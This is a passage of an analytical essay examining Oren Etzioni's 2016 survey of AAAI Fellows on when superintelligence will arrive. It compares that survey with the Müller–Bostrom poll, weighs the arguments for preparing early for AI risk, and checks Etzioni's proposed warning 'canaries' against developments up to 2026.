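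"Never" can also loosely mean "not for a very long time". Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, let people at an Oxford conference write in any year. The latest date anyone gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 3050, and the latest for a 90% chance was 10,000. A Fellow with such dates in mind might have preferred "never" to "more than 25 years", though the one who wrote "centuries" added "not never".

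People may also be able to build a superintelligence but never do so. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, did not see what incentive anyone would have to build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with broad powers to act. He could imagine machines that draw conclusions from all the world's information, but expected people to give them very little authority to act. An anonymous respondent hoped that people would give up on HLMI as they had given up on holidays on the moon. If superintelligence never arrives for this reason, people are safe from it only as long as nobody decides to build it. Russell, who also left a comment, expected economic and military pressure against such restraint.

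A Fellow might have answered "never" because they expected governments to ban superintelligence as too dangerous, or because they expected civilisation to collapse first, a possibility the question did not exclude. Such a Fellow could be as worried as Bostrom and still appear among the sceptics in Etzioni's chart. Probably few of the 20 had these reasons in mind, but it would be wrong to count those who did as reassured.

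Finally, a Fellow might have thought the question made no sense. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts about AI in 2011 and 2012, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). One of them, the AI researcher Pat Hayes, refused to give dates for human-level AI because he did not think intelligence came in levels. He said machines were already ahead of people in some ways and behind in others. If "human-level AI" meant an accurate copy of a human being, his answer was "never", mainly because nobody needed one.

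Hayes also put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI at zero and called the idea "ludicrous". This doesn't follow from his objection to levels, because someone could agree that minds don't fit on a single scale and still worry about a machine that was very good at something harmful. Pei Wang, who commented on the Müller–Bostrom poll, believed that general AI was achievable but would solve different problems from the ones people solve, so it need not surpass them in most professions. He could have answered "never" to Etzioni's question while expecting a machine that many people would call a superintelligence.

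These doubts call for different replies. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) catalogues skeptics' objections, most of which Yampolskiy thinks are mistaken. It lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" as a technical objection, but puts "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" among objections about priorities. In Etzioni's survey, people who held any of these views strongly enough to answer "never" all ticked the same box.

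### "Never" in other polls

Other surveys have also counted people who think advanced AI will never arrive. Their results range from about 1% to 41%.

| Poll | What respondents had to date | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 2006 | Machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 50 of 123 (41%) |
| Dartmouth, 2006 | Knowing the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 19 of 89 (21%) |
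| Dartmouth, 2006 | Knowing the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 15 of 110 (14%) |
| Müller–Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 10% chance of HLMI | 2 of 170 (1.2%) |
| Müller–Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 50% chance of HLMI | 7 of 170 (4.1%) |
| Müller–Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 90% chance of HLMI | 28 of 170 (16.5%) |
| Fellows survey, 2016 | Superintelligence | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The Dartmouth figures come from the anniversary conference, known as AI@50. Müller and Bostrom published three of the questions from its first day. The share answering "never" was 41% on the question about simulating intelligence and 14% on the one about the brain's architecture. Different numbers of people answered each question, but that can't explain the whole gap. If everyone who answered the architecture question also answered the simulation question, then at most 13 of the 50 people who said "never" to simulation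 skipped the architecture question. At least 37 of them answered it, and only 15 people said "never" there, so at least 22 must have given a date.

Those 22 expected people to learn enough about the brain's architecture to simulate human thought, but said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Perhaps they objected to the words "every aspect". Luke Muehlhauser, cited in AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, suggests that some people may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. He also thinks many of the voters were probably students, so the 41% is a poor guide to what established researchers believed.

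The Müller–Bostrom poll used "never" differently, letting respondents click it separately for each of the three probabilities. Clicking it for 90% meant that the chance of HLMI would never get that high, a much weaker claim than that HLMI will never exist. If people answered consistently, 21 of the 28 who clicked "never" for 90% still gave a year for 50%, so they thought HLMI had at least a 50% chance of arriving but less than 90%. The two who clicked "never" for 10% came closest to ruling it out, but they could still have given it a 5% chance.

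An earlier question in the same poll suggests there were far more doubters. Asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only two people later clicked "never" for the 10% date, so most of the 30 must have left it blank or given a year for something they had just said no method would help to produce. Tom Ziemke complained that the question offered no way to say "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved", so some doubters may have chosen the closest available option.

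No two surveys asked the same people the same question. The apparent collapse in scepticism after 2006 and its apparent recovery by 2016 could therefore be due more to changes in the respondents or the question than to any change of opinion.

### Russell's case against "impossible"

In his 2019 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Russell argued against claims that superhuman AI is impossible. He was answering a report from AI100, a Stanford project on the long-term effects of AI, which said that no "race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". As far as Russell knew, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He complained that the report gave no evidence, and asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

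The brain is an arrangement of atoms that evolution had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and it would be a strange coincidence if nothing better were possible. But this argument shows only that a superior machine could exist, not that people can design one or will choose to. It doesn't fully answer Bishop's objection either, which was to algorithms. He could accept that some other arrangement of atoms might do what he thought no program could.

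Russell also infers a lot from the AI100 sentence, which is qualified by "probably" and is about robots like those in films. He likens it to an announcement by cancer biologists that they always knew there would never be a cure. The comparison would be fair if most AI researchers were trying to build a general intelligence, but Müller and Bostrom describe that goal as "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most of the field, which works on specific problems. A Fellow who had spent thirty years on planning or computer vision could answer "never" without rejecting any of that work.

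Russell suspects that the real motive is tribalism, with researchers uniting against what they see as attacks on AI. That may be true of some of the 20 Fellows, but he had no way of knowing, and a claim can be right even if people make it for bad reasons. He ends by saying that sceptics "have not even tried to explain" why superintelligent AI will never be developed, but Bishop and Dietterich had both tried in comments on a poll that Russell had answered.

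### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In the rebuttal, Dafoe and Russell made a related point with a historical example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction, and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years.

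The example works best against Fellows who thought superintelligence was too hard. Physicists in 1933 already knew that atoms contained enormous energy, but Rutherford wrongly thought that nobody would find a practical way to extract it. He was as well placed to judge as anyone alive and was still wrong, so a Fellow's "never" should not persuade anyone that the chance is zero.

It does not show that the Fellows were wrong, though. Dafoe and Russell picked a case in which the sceptic was wrong, but sceptics have also been right. In his comment on the Müller–Bostrom poll, Benjamin Kuipers gave an example from almost the same years. The mathematician David Hilbert hoped to mechanise mathematics, which seemed far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Kuipers used the theorem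 to show that an obstacle can appear as unexpectedly as Szilard's idea did, though he did not think the theorem itself was a barrier to AI.

A fairer test would be to collect many confident predictions that some technology would never work and count how many failed. Even then, someone would have to decide whether superintelligence is more like nuclear power or perpetual motion, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

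### The headline about inevitability

Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni's headline "could just as easily have been" that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. The 75% is correct, since 60 of the 80 respondents chose a period in which superintelligence would arrive. But "inevitable" is wrong, because respondents could tick "more than 25 years" if they expected superintelligence without being certain of it.

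AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) suggests that people who say when something will happen may mean the date by which they think it has a 50% chance. In the Müller–Bostrom poll, 21 people gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI but clicked "never" for 90%. They would probably have chosen a date on a form like Etzioni's, even though none of them thought HLMI was inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell made the remark in brackets, perhaps mainly to parody Etzioni's headline, but they still repeated his mistake of attributing to the Fellows an opinion he had not asked them about. An accurate headline would have been "Three quarters of the Fellows who replied expect superintelligence eventually".

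## Whether the answers contradict the earlier poll

Etzioni presented his figures as a correction to the Müller–Bostrom poll, and Dafoe and Russell replied that the two sets of results were "entirely consistent". Their disagreement is hard to check because the poll did not ask for a date for superintelligence. Comparing it with the Fellows survey requires combining its dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with its answers on how soon superintelligence would follow.

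### Four groups and four questions

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to fill in an online form between late 2012 and the spring of 2013, sent up to two reminders, and got 170 replies. Some people belonged to more than one of the four groups, and their replies counted once for each group, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have replied.

The first question was about research approaches, and was partly meant to make people think about what HLMI would involve before they gave dates for it in the second. In the third and fourth, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The third was about the step from HLMI to superintelligence. The fourth was about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity, and respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

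| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (philosophy and theory conference) | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| AGI (two Oxford meetings) | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| EETN (Greek AI association) | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 (most cited authors) | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
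| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians. The last column is the sum of the mean probabilities for the two bad outcomes. The TOP100 group gave a mean of 13% to "on balance bad" and 8% to "extremely bad", and a combined mean of 60% to the two good outcomes. Its median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI were 2024 and 2070.

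Some summaries of the poll give different dates for TOP100. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the dates for all four groups combined, probably because of a copying error. The same table gives PT-AI a response rate of 43%, but 43 was the number of replies. The paper's figures are the ones to use, and the difference matters here because it moves the TOP100 median for HLMI by ten years.

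### Who the 170 were

The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies and was the most optimistic about progress. Its median date for HLMI was 2040, the same as the combined median, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. It also put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 90%, and no other group went above 60%. The combined figure of 75% therefore depends heavily on people who had recently attended a conference about building general AI. Both conference groups also knew who was running the poll, since they had attended the pollsters' own events.

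*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of a series of notes on Bostrom's book, reports that Luke Muehlhauser suspected this kind of sampling bias made such surveys of little use. The notes include a rough test using public predictions made since 2000. Predictions from researchers working on general AI looked like the more optimistic half of those from AI researchers as a whole. The notes suggest that selection could have shifted the median by as much as a few decades, but add that people working on general AI might simply understand its prospects better.

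TOP100 is the obvious group to compare with the Fellows. Its members were senior, older than the average academic and often American, and most did technical work. But there were only 29 of them, and they disagreed widely. Their dates for a 50% chance of HLMI had a standard deviation of 110 years. The mean was 2072, well after the median, because a few very late dates pulled it up. One more reply might have moved the median noticeably. Etzioni had 80 replies from similar researchers, so on numbers alone his was the better sample.

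### Three late replies

Müller and Bostrom pressed non-respondents for replies and got two more from TOP100 and one from the 11 people they pressed in PT-AI. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased towards optimism, and EETN because they could not tell which of its members had replied.

The paper reports only how far the new answers were from those of each group, but it is easy to work backwards. The two from TOP100 gave average dates of 2015, 2025 and 2030 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. These are extraordinarily early. A search for missing sceptics had turned up two of the poll's greater optimists. The PT-AI respondent expected HLMI much later, giving a 50% date of 2083 or 2103. (The paper's comparison with the group's mean implies the first and its comparison with the median implies the second, so one of the published differences must be wrong.)

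Two answers with early dates are very weak evidence about the 71 members of TOP100 who had not replied. If two thirds of the 71 expected HLMI later than the group's median, two people picked from them at random would still both give earlier dates about one time in nine. The two were not really picked at random either, because someone who thinks machines will soon match people may well be easier to persuade to answer a questionnaire about it.

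### The chance of superintelligence by 2041

The TOP100 medians can be turned into a rough probability that superintelligence arrives before early 2041, when Etzioni's "more than 25 years" began.

HLMI has to come before superintelligence, and the TOP100 median dates were 2024 for a 10% chance of HLMI and 2050 for a 50% chance. If the additional 40 percentage points are spread evenly over those 26 years, each year adds about 1.5 points, and the chance of HLMI by 2041 is about 36%.

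Superintelligence then has to follow HLMI in the years that remain. The chance of this is 5% with two years left and 50% with thirty. Straight lines from zero through these points give about 29% with 17 years left. The chance for any period is the probability that HLMI arrives in it, multiplied by the average probability that superintelligence follows in time.

| HLMI arrives | Chance of this | Years left until 2041 | Average chance that superintelligence follows in time | Product |
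|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2024 | 10.0% | 28 to 17 | 37.9% | 3.8% |
| 2024–2039 | 23.1% | 17 to 2 | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| 2039–2041 | 3.1% | 2 to 0 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| **Total** | **36.2%** | | | **7.8%** |

So the TOP100 medians imply a chance of about 8%. Most of the drop from 36% comes from the step between HLMI and superintelligence, which TOP100 respondents expected to be slow, so the poll's well-known date of 2040 is a poor guide to what they thought about superintelligence.

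The calculation assumes that the lag is the same whether HLMI arrives in 2020 or 2040, although a later machine might improve faster because it would have better hardware. It also treats the medians as one person's beliefs. The respondent who gave the median date may have given a lag estimate far from the median, and multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products.

The straight lines also affect the result, because the published points fit whether TOP100 expected superintelligence soon after the two-year mark or not for decades. Without the straight lines, the same medians are consistent with anything from about 0.5% to 25%. The low figure assumes that HLMI and superintelligence both arrive as late as the medians permit, and the high figure assumes that both arrive as early as they permit.

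The choice of group also makes a difference. The same calculation gives these results for the others:

| Group | Implied chance of superintelligence by 2041 |
|---|---|
| TOP100 | 8% |
| EETN | 10% |
| PT-AI | 11% |
| AGI | 22% |
| All, using the combined medians | 17% |

### Why 8% and 7.5% are not the same finding

The TOP100 figure of 8% is very close to the 7.5% of Fellows who chose a date within 25 years, but this doesn't show that the surveys agree, because the 8% is a probability and the 7.5% is a share of people. If all 80 Fellows had held the beliefs in the TOP100 calculation, the chart would have shown 0% for dates within 25 years, as it would for the imaginary Fellows who all saw a 30% chance.

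The two numbers would have to match only if every Fellow were certain either that superintelligence would arrive by 2041 or that it would not. The average probability would then equal the share of Fellows who were certain it would. Real opinions are more mixed. The six Fellows who chose "10–25 years" were much more optimistic than the rest, and the earlier poll also had a few such people. The two late respondents from TOP100, whose 50% dates for HLMI averaged 2025, might well have chosen that option.

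Etzioni's results would have been just as compatible with a poll figure of 20%. Every figure in the table of groups falls within Manski's range of 4% to 54% for the Fellows' average probability.

There are also reasons to expect the two surveys to differ. The stricter definition and the missing condition about disruption should have pushed the Fellows' answers later. But they answered three years after TOP100, and AlphaGo's success may have led some of them to expect superintelligence sooner. These differences are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

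### How far the surveys agree

A better argument for consistency doesn't need the 8%. Even the highest probability of superintelligence by 2041 that the TOP100 medians allow, 25%, leaves 75% for later dates and "never". Someone with those beliefs who chose the most likely option on Etzioni's form would have ticked one of the last two, as 74 of the 80 Fellows did. If most Fellows had expected superintelligence by 2041, or if the TOP100 group had thought it likely by then, at least one survey would have been badly misleading about senior researchers, but neither group expected it that soon.

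Dafoe and Russell argue more briefly that more than half of Bostrom's respondents gave dates beyond 25 years for a 50% chance of mere human-level intelligence, so his data would have predicted that somewhat more than half of the Fellows would choose "more than 25 years". Their claim about Bostrom's respondents is correct if the 25 years are counted from when people answered the poll, because that period ends in 2037 or 2038 and the combined median was 2040. If the period ends in 2041, as in Etzioni's survey, it's no longer clear that more than half of all the respondents gave a later date, though the claim is still true of the TOP100 group, whose median was 2050.

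The second part compares the wrong numbers. Someone who expects HLMI to come late has reason to expect superintelligence late or never, so the prediction should be compared with the 92.5% who chose either of the last two options. That figure is consistent with the prediction of "more than half", but so would 55% have been. The 67.5% that Dafoe and Russell cite depends on how many of the 92.5% chose "never", and the earlier poll provides almost no evidence about that.

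The TOP100 medians give HLMI a 90% chance by 2070 and superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years, so the chance of superintelligence by 2100 is at least 45% on the same assumption about the lag. That leaves up to 55% for all later dates and "never" combined, and there is no way to divide it between them because Müller and Bostrom offered no "never" option for superintelligence. The quarter of Fellows who answered "never" may therefore show more scepticism than TOP100 had, or the same amount.

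The results are therefore compatible, and Etzioni was wrong to think that his survey refuted Bostrom's poll. "Entirely consistent" is too strong if it means that the two groups held the same views. Bostrom had already acknowledged that he thought the medians in his poll put too little probability on late dates, so his own opinion was not the one Etzioni was trying to refute. If Bostrom was right, the poll's respondents should have been closer to the Fellows who chose the later options.

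Dafoe and Russell may have had better evidence in their longer analysis, which, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, found the results of the two polls similar. But searches turn up no copy of it, and neither the article nor the institute's notice explains how they compared the results, so the analysis adds little evidence that anyone can now check.

### The claim about bad outcomes

Dafoe and Russell also write that more than half of the poll's respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They presumably mean the TOP100 respondents, the only group they mention, though they could mean all 170.

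The published averages can't confirm this for either group. TOP100's mean of 21% could come from 29 people who all answered 21%, which would make the claim true of everyone. At the other extreme, it could come from three people who answered 100% and 26 who answered about 12%, so that only three reached 15%. The combined mean of 31% could also come from very different sets of answers.

Bostrom's book does not settle the question either. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the book's chart shows "renormalized median" responses, which appear to be the medians for each of the five outcomes, rescaled to add up to 100%. The chart lists "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" separately, but the claim is about each person's total for the two. Someone who answered 8% and 7% would count towards the claim despite giving less than 15% to each.

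Dafoe and Russell probably worked from the individual answers, since the 15% threshold does not appear in the paper. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data online, but PT-AI's *ai polls* results page now shows a reference to the paper and no table of answers. With the data, anyone could count how many people reached 15% and work out the chance each person gave to superintelligence by 2041. Those figures would be much better to compare with the Fellows' answers than a sum based on medians.

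The claim is plausible, and the means alone show that TOP100 as a group did not dismiss the danger. But the question was about the effects of HLMI, so a respondent could have been thinking of mass unemployment caused by machines no smarter than a typical worker. Müller and Bostrom nevertheless discuss the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". The 8% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" is closer to the threat in Etzioni's headline.

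## From "more than 25 years" to "not a threat"

Etzioni's headline could have been right even though his survey did not refute Bostrom's poll. If a late arrival means there is no danger, and the Fellows saw it that way, then most of them were unworried, whatever the earlier respondents had thought. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. Of the Fellows who replied, 92.5% chose "more than 25 years" or "never".
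2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. Anything beyond the foreseeable horizon is not a threat.
4. Therefore experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat.

Dafoe and Russell describe all of this except the third step, which is a reconstruction. Etzioni needs that step, or something close to it, to conclude from the answer "more than 25 years" that superintelligence is not a threat, and his critics report no argument for it.

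The phrase "foreseeable horizon" makes the step from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat" look smaller than it is. If nobody can make useful predictions about the world after 2041, nobody can usefully predict that it will be safe.

### What the Fellows would have had to believe

The headline was about what experts think, so the inference requires the Fellows to have believed that distant things are harmless. Even if nothing so distant is a threat, a Fellow could have expected superintelligence in 2060 and been very worried about it. And if all 80 had wrongly dismissed distant risks, the headline would still have accurately reported their opinion.

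Etzioni never asked the Fellows whether distant risks mattered, and some of the press coverage obscured this. BioEdge wrote that 92% of those surveyed "thought that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon", presenting Etzioni's phrase as the Fellows' own opinion. Inverse ran a headline telling readers not to worry because the singularity, loosely the moment when machines overtake people, was decades away.

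Russell is the clearest counterexample, since he chose "more than 25 years" and was worried. Bostrom, another counterexample, expected later dates than the medians in his own poll and said his book did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell add Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who all pointed to risks from AI but, as far as Dafoe and Russell knew, never claimed that superintelligence was imminent.

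Luke Muehlhauser set out this combination of views two years before Etzioni's survey, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. One of the mistakes he described was to think that the case for worrying about AI assumes machines will soon match people. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin anyway, because they thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

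Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher and the author of a book on existential risk, holds similar views today. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred, and he called for a moratorium on superintelligence. These dates are late only by 2026 standards, and Ord's median would fall under "10–25 years" on Etzioni's form. His concern is therefore not evidence that people worry about things more than 25 years away.

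Ord's reasoning still bears on Etzioni's argument. He imagines a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town should plan an evacuation in case the eruption comes soon, and also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. It should not prepare only for whichever date is more convenient.

### When to start preparing

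Whether a danger is far off depends on how long it takes to prepare for it. If preparation takes 30 years, a danger 40 years away leaves ten years to spare.

Roughly, people should start now if the chance that superintelligence arrives before they would otherwise have finished, multiplied by the harm the work would avert, is greater than the cost of starting now. The comparison is with starting later, so the exact condition is:

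*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that superintelligence arrives when the work would be finished if people had started early but not if they had started late. *r* is how much finished work lowers the chance of catastrophe, *H* is the size of the catastrophe, and *C* is the extra cost of starting early. Arrivals at other times don't affect the comparison, because the work would be finished under both starts or unfinished under both.

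Suppose the work takes 30 years, so that starting in 2016 means finishing in 2046, and waiting 25 years means finishing in 2071. Suppose a Fellow gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving between those dates, which is consistent with ticking "more than 25 years". Suppose also that the chance of human extinction falls from 5% to 4% if the work is finished before superintelligence arrives, and that starting early costs an extra $100 million a year for 25 years, or $2.5 billion. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so the early start saves an expected 0.25 × 0.01 × 7.4 billion = 18.5 million lives, at about $135 each.

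All these numbers except the population are invented, so it helps to see what happens when one of them changes.

| Chance of arrival between 2046 and 2071 | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.5 million | $135 |
| 1% | 740,000 | $3,400 |
| 0.1% | 74,000 | $34,000 |

If the same money spent on something else would save a life for every $5,000, an early start is worth it in the first two rows but not in the last, so dates do matter. A Fellow who was nearly sure that superintelligence was centuries away and one who expected it around 2055 would both have ticked "more than 25 years", but on these assumptions only the first could sensibly have wanted to wait.

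The result also depends on how much good the work does. With a 25% chance of arrival, the early start still beats the alternative if it lowers the chance of extinction by as little as 0.027 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,700. Someone who thinks nobody in 2016 knew enough to do anything useful would say the work doesn't achieve even that small a reduction.

The calculation omits future generations, whose lives would strengthen the case for starting early, and the possibility that half-finished work is better than none. It also omits the chance that the problem becomes easier to solve as researchers learn more about the machines, which is a reason to wait.

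### How far the climate comparison goes

Dafoe and Russell wrote that if Etzioni were right, nobody should worry about climate change either, and anyone who warned of its worst effects would deserve a scolding. The analogy is a good answer to the bare claim that nothing more than 25 years away is a threat, but climate change and superintelligence differ in ways that matter for when to act.

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so each year of delay makes the eventual warming worse. A year of delay in preparing for superintelligence leaves one less year to prepare, but it may not make the machines any more dangerous. By 2016 climate scientists could also measure warming that had already happened and explain its cause, while nobody had a comparable measurement for superintelligence, and a quarter of the Fellows who replied thought it would never exist.

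Muehlhauser's version of the comparison is more modest and holds up better. He offered two possible parallels without claiming to know which was right. The study of AI risk might have been where climate science was by 1975, when a few scientists had made an initial case but there was no consensus. Or it might have been where the study of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, was in 1980, a few years before the Montreal Protocol largely dealt with them.

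The comparison may also make the AI problem look too easy. Yoshua Bengio has said that climate change gave people decades to respond and that AI may not, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Warming is also gradual enough for governments to respond as it happens, which may not be possible if AI improves in sudden jumps.

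### The best case for waiting

The best argument for Etzioni's side is that early work may be useless. An engineer writing safety rules for passenger aircraft in 1880 would not have known whether the aircraft would have fixed or flapping wings. Muehlhauser conceded that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research. In the calculation, *r* could be close to zero in 2016 and much larger in 2040.

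Dafoe and Russell say the central problem is how to give the right objectives to a machine cleverer than its makers. They say Norbert Wiener stated it clearly in 1960 and that it was still unsolved in 2016. This history supports either side of the dispute. The 56 years without a solution suggest that the work takes a long time and should start early. They could also mean that starting early achieves little, although few people had tried.

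Etzioni's second complaint is that worry about superintelligence draws effort away from present harms. He told GeekWire in 2016 that the effect of automation on jobs was "a very real concern", and by 2020 he had added discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public affairs broadcaster TVW, describes sceptics who think that talk of doomsday distracts from immediate effects and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

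A researcher who spends a year on one problem can't spend it on the other, and that loss belongs in *C*. Its size depends on how many people would otherwise have worked on hiring or sentencing software, and Etzioni gave no figures. Someone who becomes worried about AI for one reason is at least as likely to start paying attention to the others as to neglect them.

The third argument concerns tiny probabilities. Etzioni wrote in 2020 that theorists like Bostrom want people to plan for very unlikely disasters "as though they were inevitable". He called this a modern version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is an eternity in hell. Such arguments can justify anything, he said. A god who sends people to hell for every Christian act is also very improbable, but the infinite punishment would give people just as much reason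 to avoid church.

This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on infinite costs, but the calculation above uses a finite harm and a 1 in 400 chance that the early start prevents it. The last row of the table shows that the calculation does not justify preparing for everything. The objection has more force against people who count all the generations who might live, since the harm is then so large that almost any probability is enough to justify preparing. There is no agreement on where to draw the line.

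Etzioni's own survey also makes it hard to call superintelligence a remote possibility, since 60 of the 80 Fellows expected it eventually. In the GeekWire interview he said an asteroid was much more likely to annihilate life on earth than AI was to "turn evil", which he thought "improbable and hundreds of years in the future", though governments pay astronomers to look for such asteroids. If his calm depended on superintelligence being hundreds of years away, the survey could not show that the Fellows shared it, because the last dated option was "more than 25 years".

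Etzioni had another reason for calm, which did not depend on dates. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quotes him as saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that a clever machine would not create its own goals or have a will of its own, so it would have no reason to turn on anyone. If that is right, superintelligence would be no threat even if it arrived next year, and the survey is irrelevant. But Dafoe and Russell feared a machine that, without any will of its own, pursues the objective people gave it in ways those people did not foresee and perhaps cannot undo.

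### Etzioni's canaries

In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni built on his case for waiting by proposing "canaries in the coal mines of AI", achievements that would warn people that human-level AI was getting close. He later explained in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that he had grown tired of the "speculative back and forth" about whether it could happen in five years and wanted a more empirical approach to the question.

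Etzioni's favourite canary was a program that formulates its own learning problems. In machine learning as of 2020, people chose the task, collected and labelled the data, and decided what counted as success, while the machine only found the statistical patterns. Etzioni said that calling this learning was like saying baby penguins know how to fish, when their parents catch the fish, chew it and put it in their mouths. The other canaries were self-driving cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors that can handle a wide range of cases, and an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Alexa answered "I don't know that one" when he told it that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do.

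Etzioni thought that worrying about AI turning evil before any warning signs appeared was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison he took from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Once a warning sign appeared, he expected there to be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross. A later essay in Noema makes a similar case, listing checkpoints on the way to human extinction that would show the risk had become more pressing.

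This is a better argument than the one from the survey because Etzioni specifies what evidence would change his mind and does not treat 25 years as a special cutoff. He can also use it to answer people who want work to begin at once, because waiting for a signal takes less effort than preparing for something that may never come.

The obvious weakness is the claim about ample time. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, an almost paragraph-by-paragraph reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that most of the canaries would give real warnings. But it argues that they would do so when human-level AI was already close, and asks whether people should start preparing before then. Etzioni had himself ruled out the full Turing test as a canary because a machine that passed it would already be at human level, and he noted that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly.

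A canary is useful only if it dies early enough to leave time to prepare. Etzioni did not estimate how much warning his canaries would give or how long preparation would take. A few years might be enough to fit an off-switch, but if preparation takes several decades, as Muehlhauser expected, a canary that dies ten years before superintelligence dies decades too late. The reply argues that off-switches and red lines are a naive idea of what preparation involves, and compares waiting for canaries with refusing to fund public health agencies until a local epidemic begins to spread. The comparison was timely because COVID-19 was just becoming a pandemic.

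In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an online summary of the proposal, Englander (2020) reads Etzioni as accepting that people should prepare now if the risk is significant. If that reading is right, Etzioni and his critics disagreed mainly about how likely the warning was to come too late.

### The canaries in 2026

The conversational canary is dead by any ordinary standard. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three years after Etzioni's article, and people now hold long conversations with such programs about law, medicine and their marriages. GeekWire reports that Etzioni himself once got so tired of following ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions that he asked it whether it worked for him or he worked for it.

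Self-driving cars are harder to judge. Waymo, Google's sister company, gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company's figures in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) cover 271.3 million miles without a driver. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo produced the comparison and has an interest in the result, but a more than fivefold gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

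By that measure the cars are already better than people. But Etzioni distinguished reducing accidents, which he thought was enough to justify putting limited self-driving cars on the road, from human-level driving, which would kill the canary. He stressed how badly AI can fail in unusual situations. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents, and it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Most human drivers can recognise a construction zone, so Etzioni could fairly say that the cars have not reached human-level driving, though they seem to be getting close.

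AI doctors are further behind. The AI system MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. But in a Kenyan trial described in the same article, AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failures. Utah lets a program write initial prescriptions on its own, but only for acne. Clinicians check every prescription for the first 100 patients and then move to weekly reviews, according to Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor*. The acne program falls well short of what Etzioni wanted, which was a program that could interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues across a wide range of illnesses.

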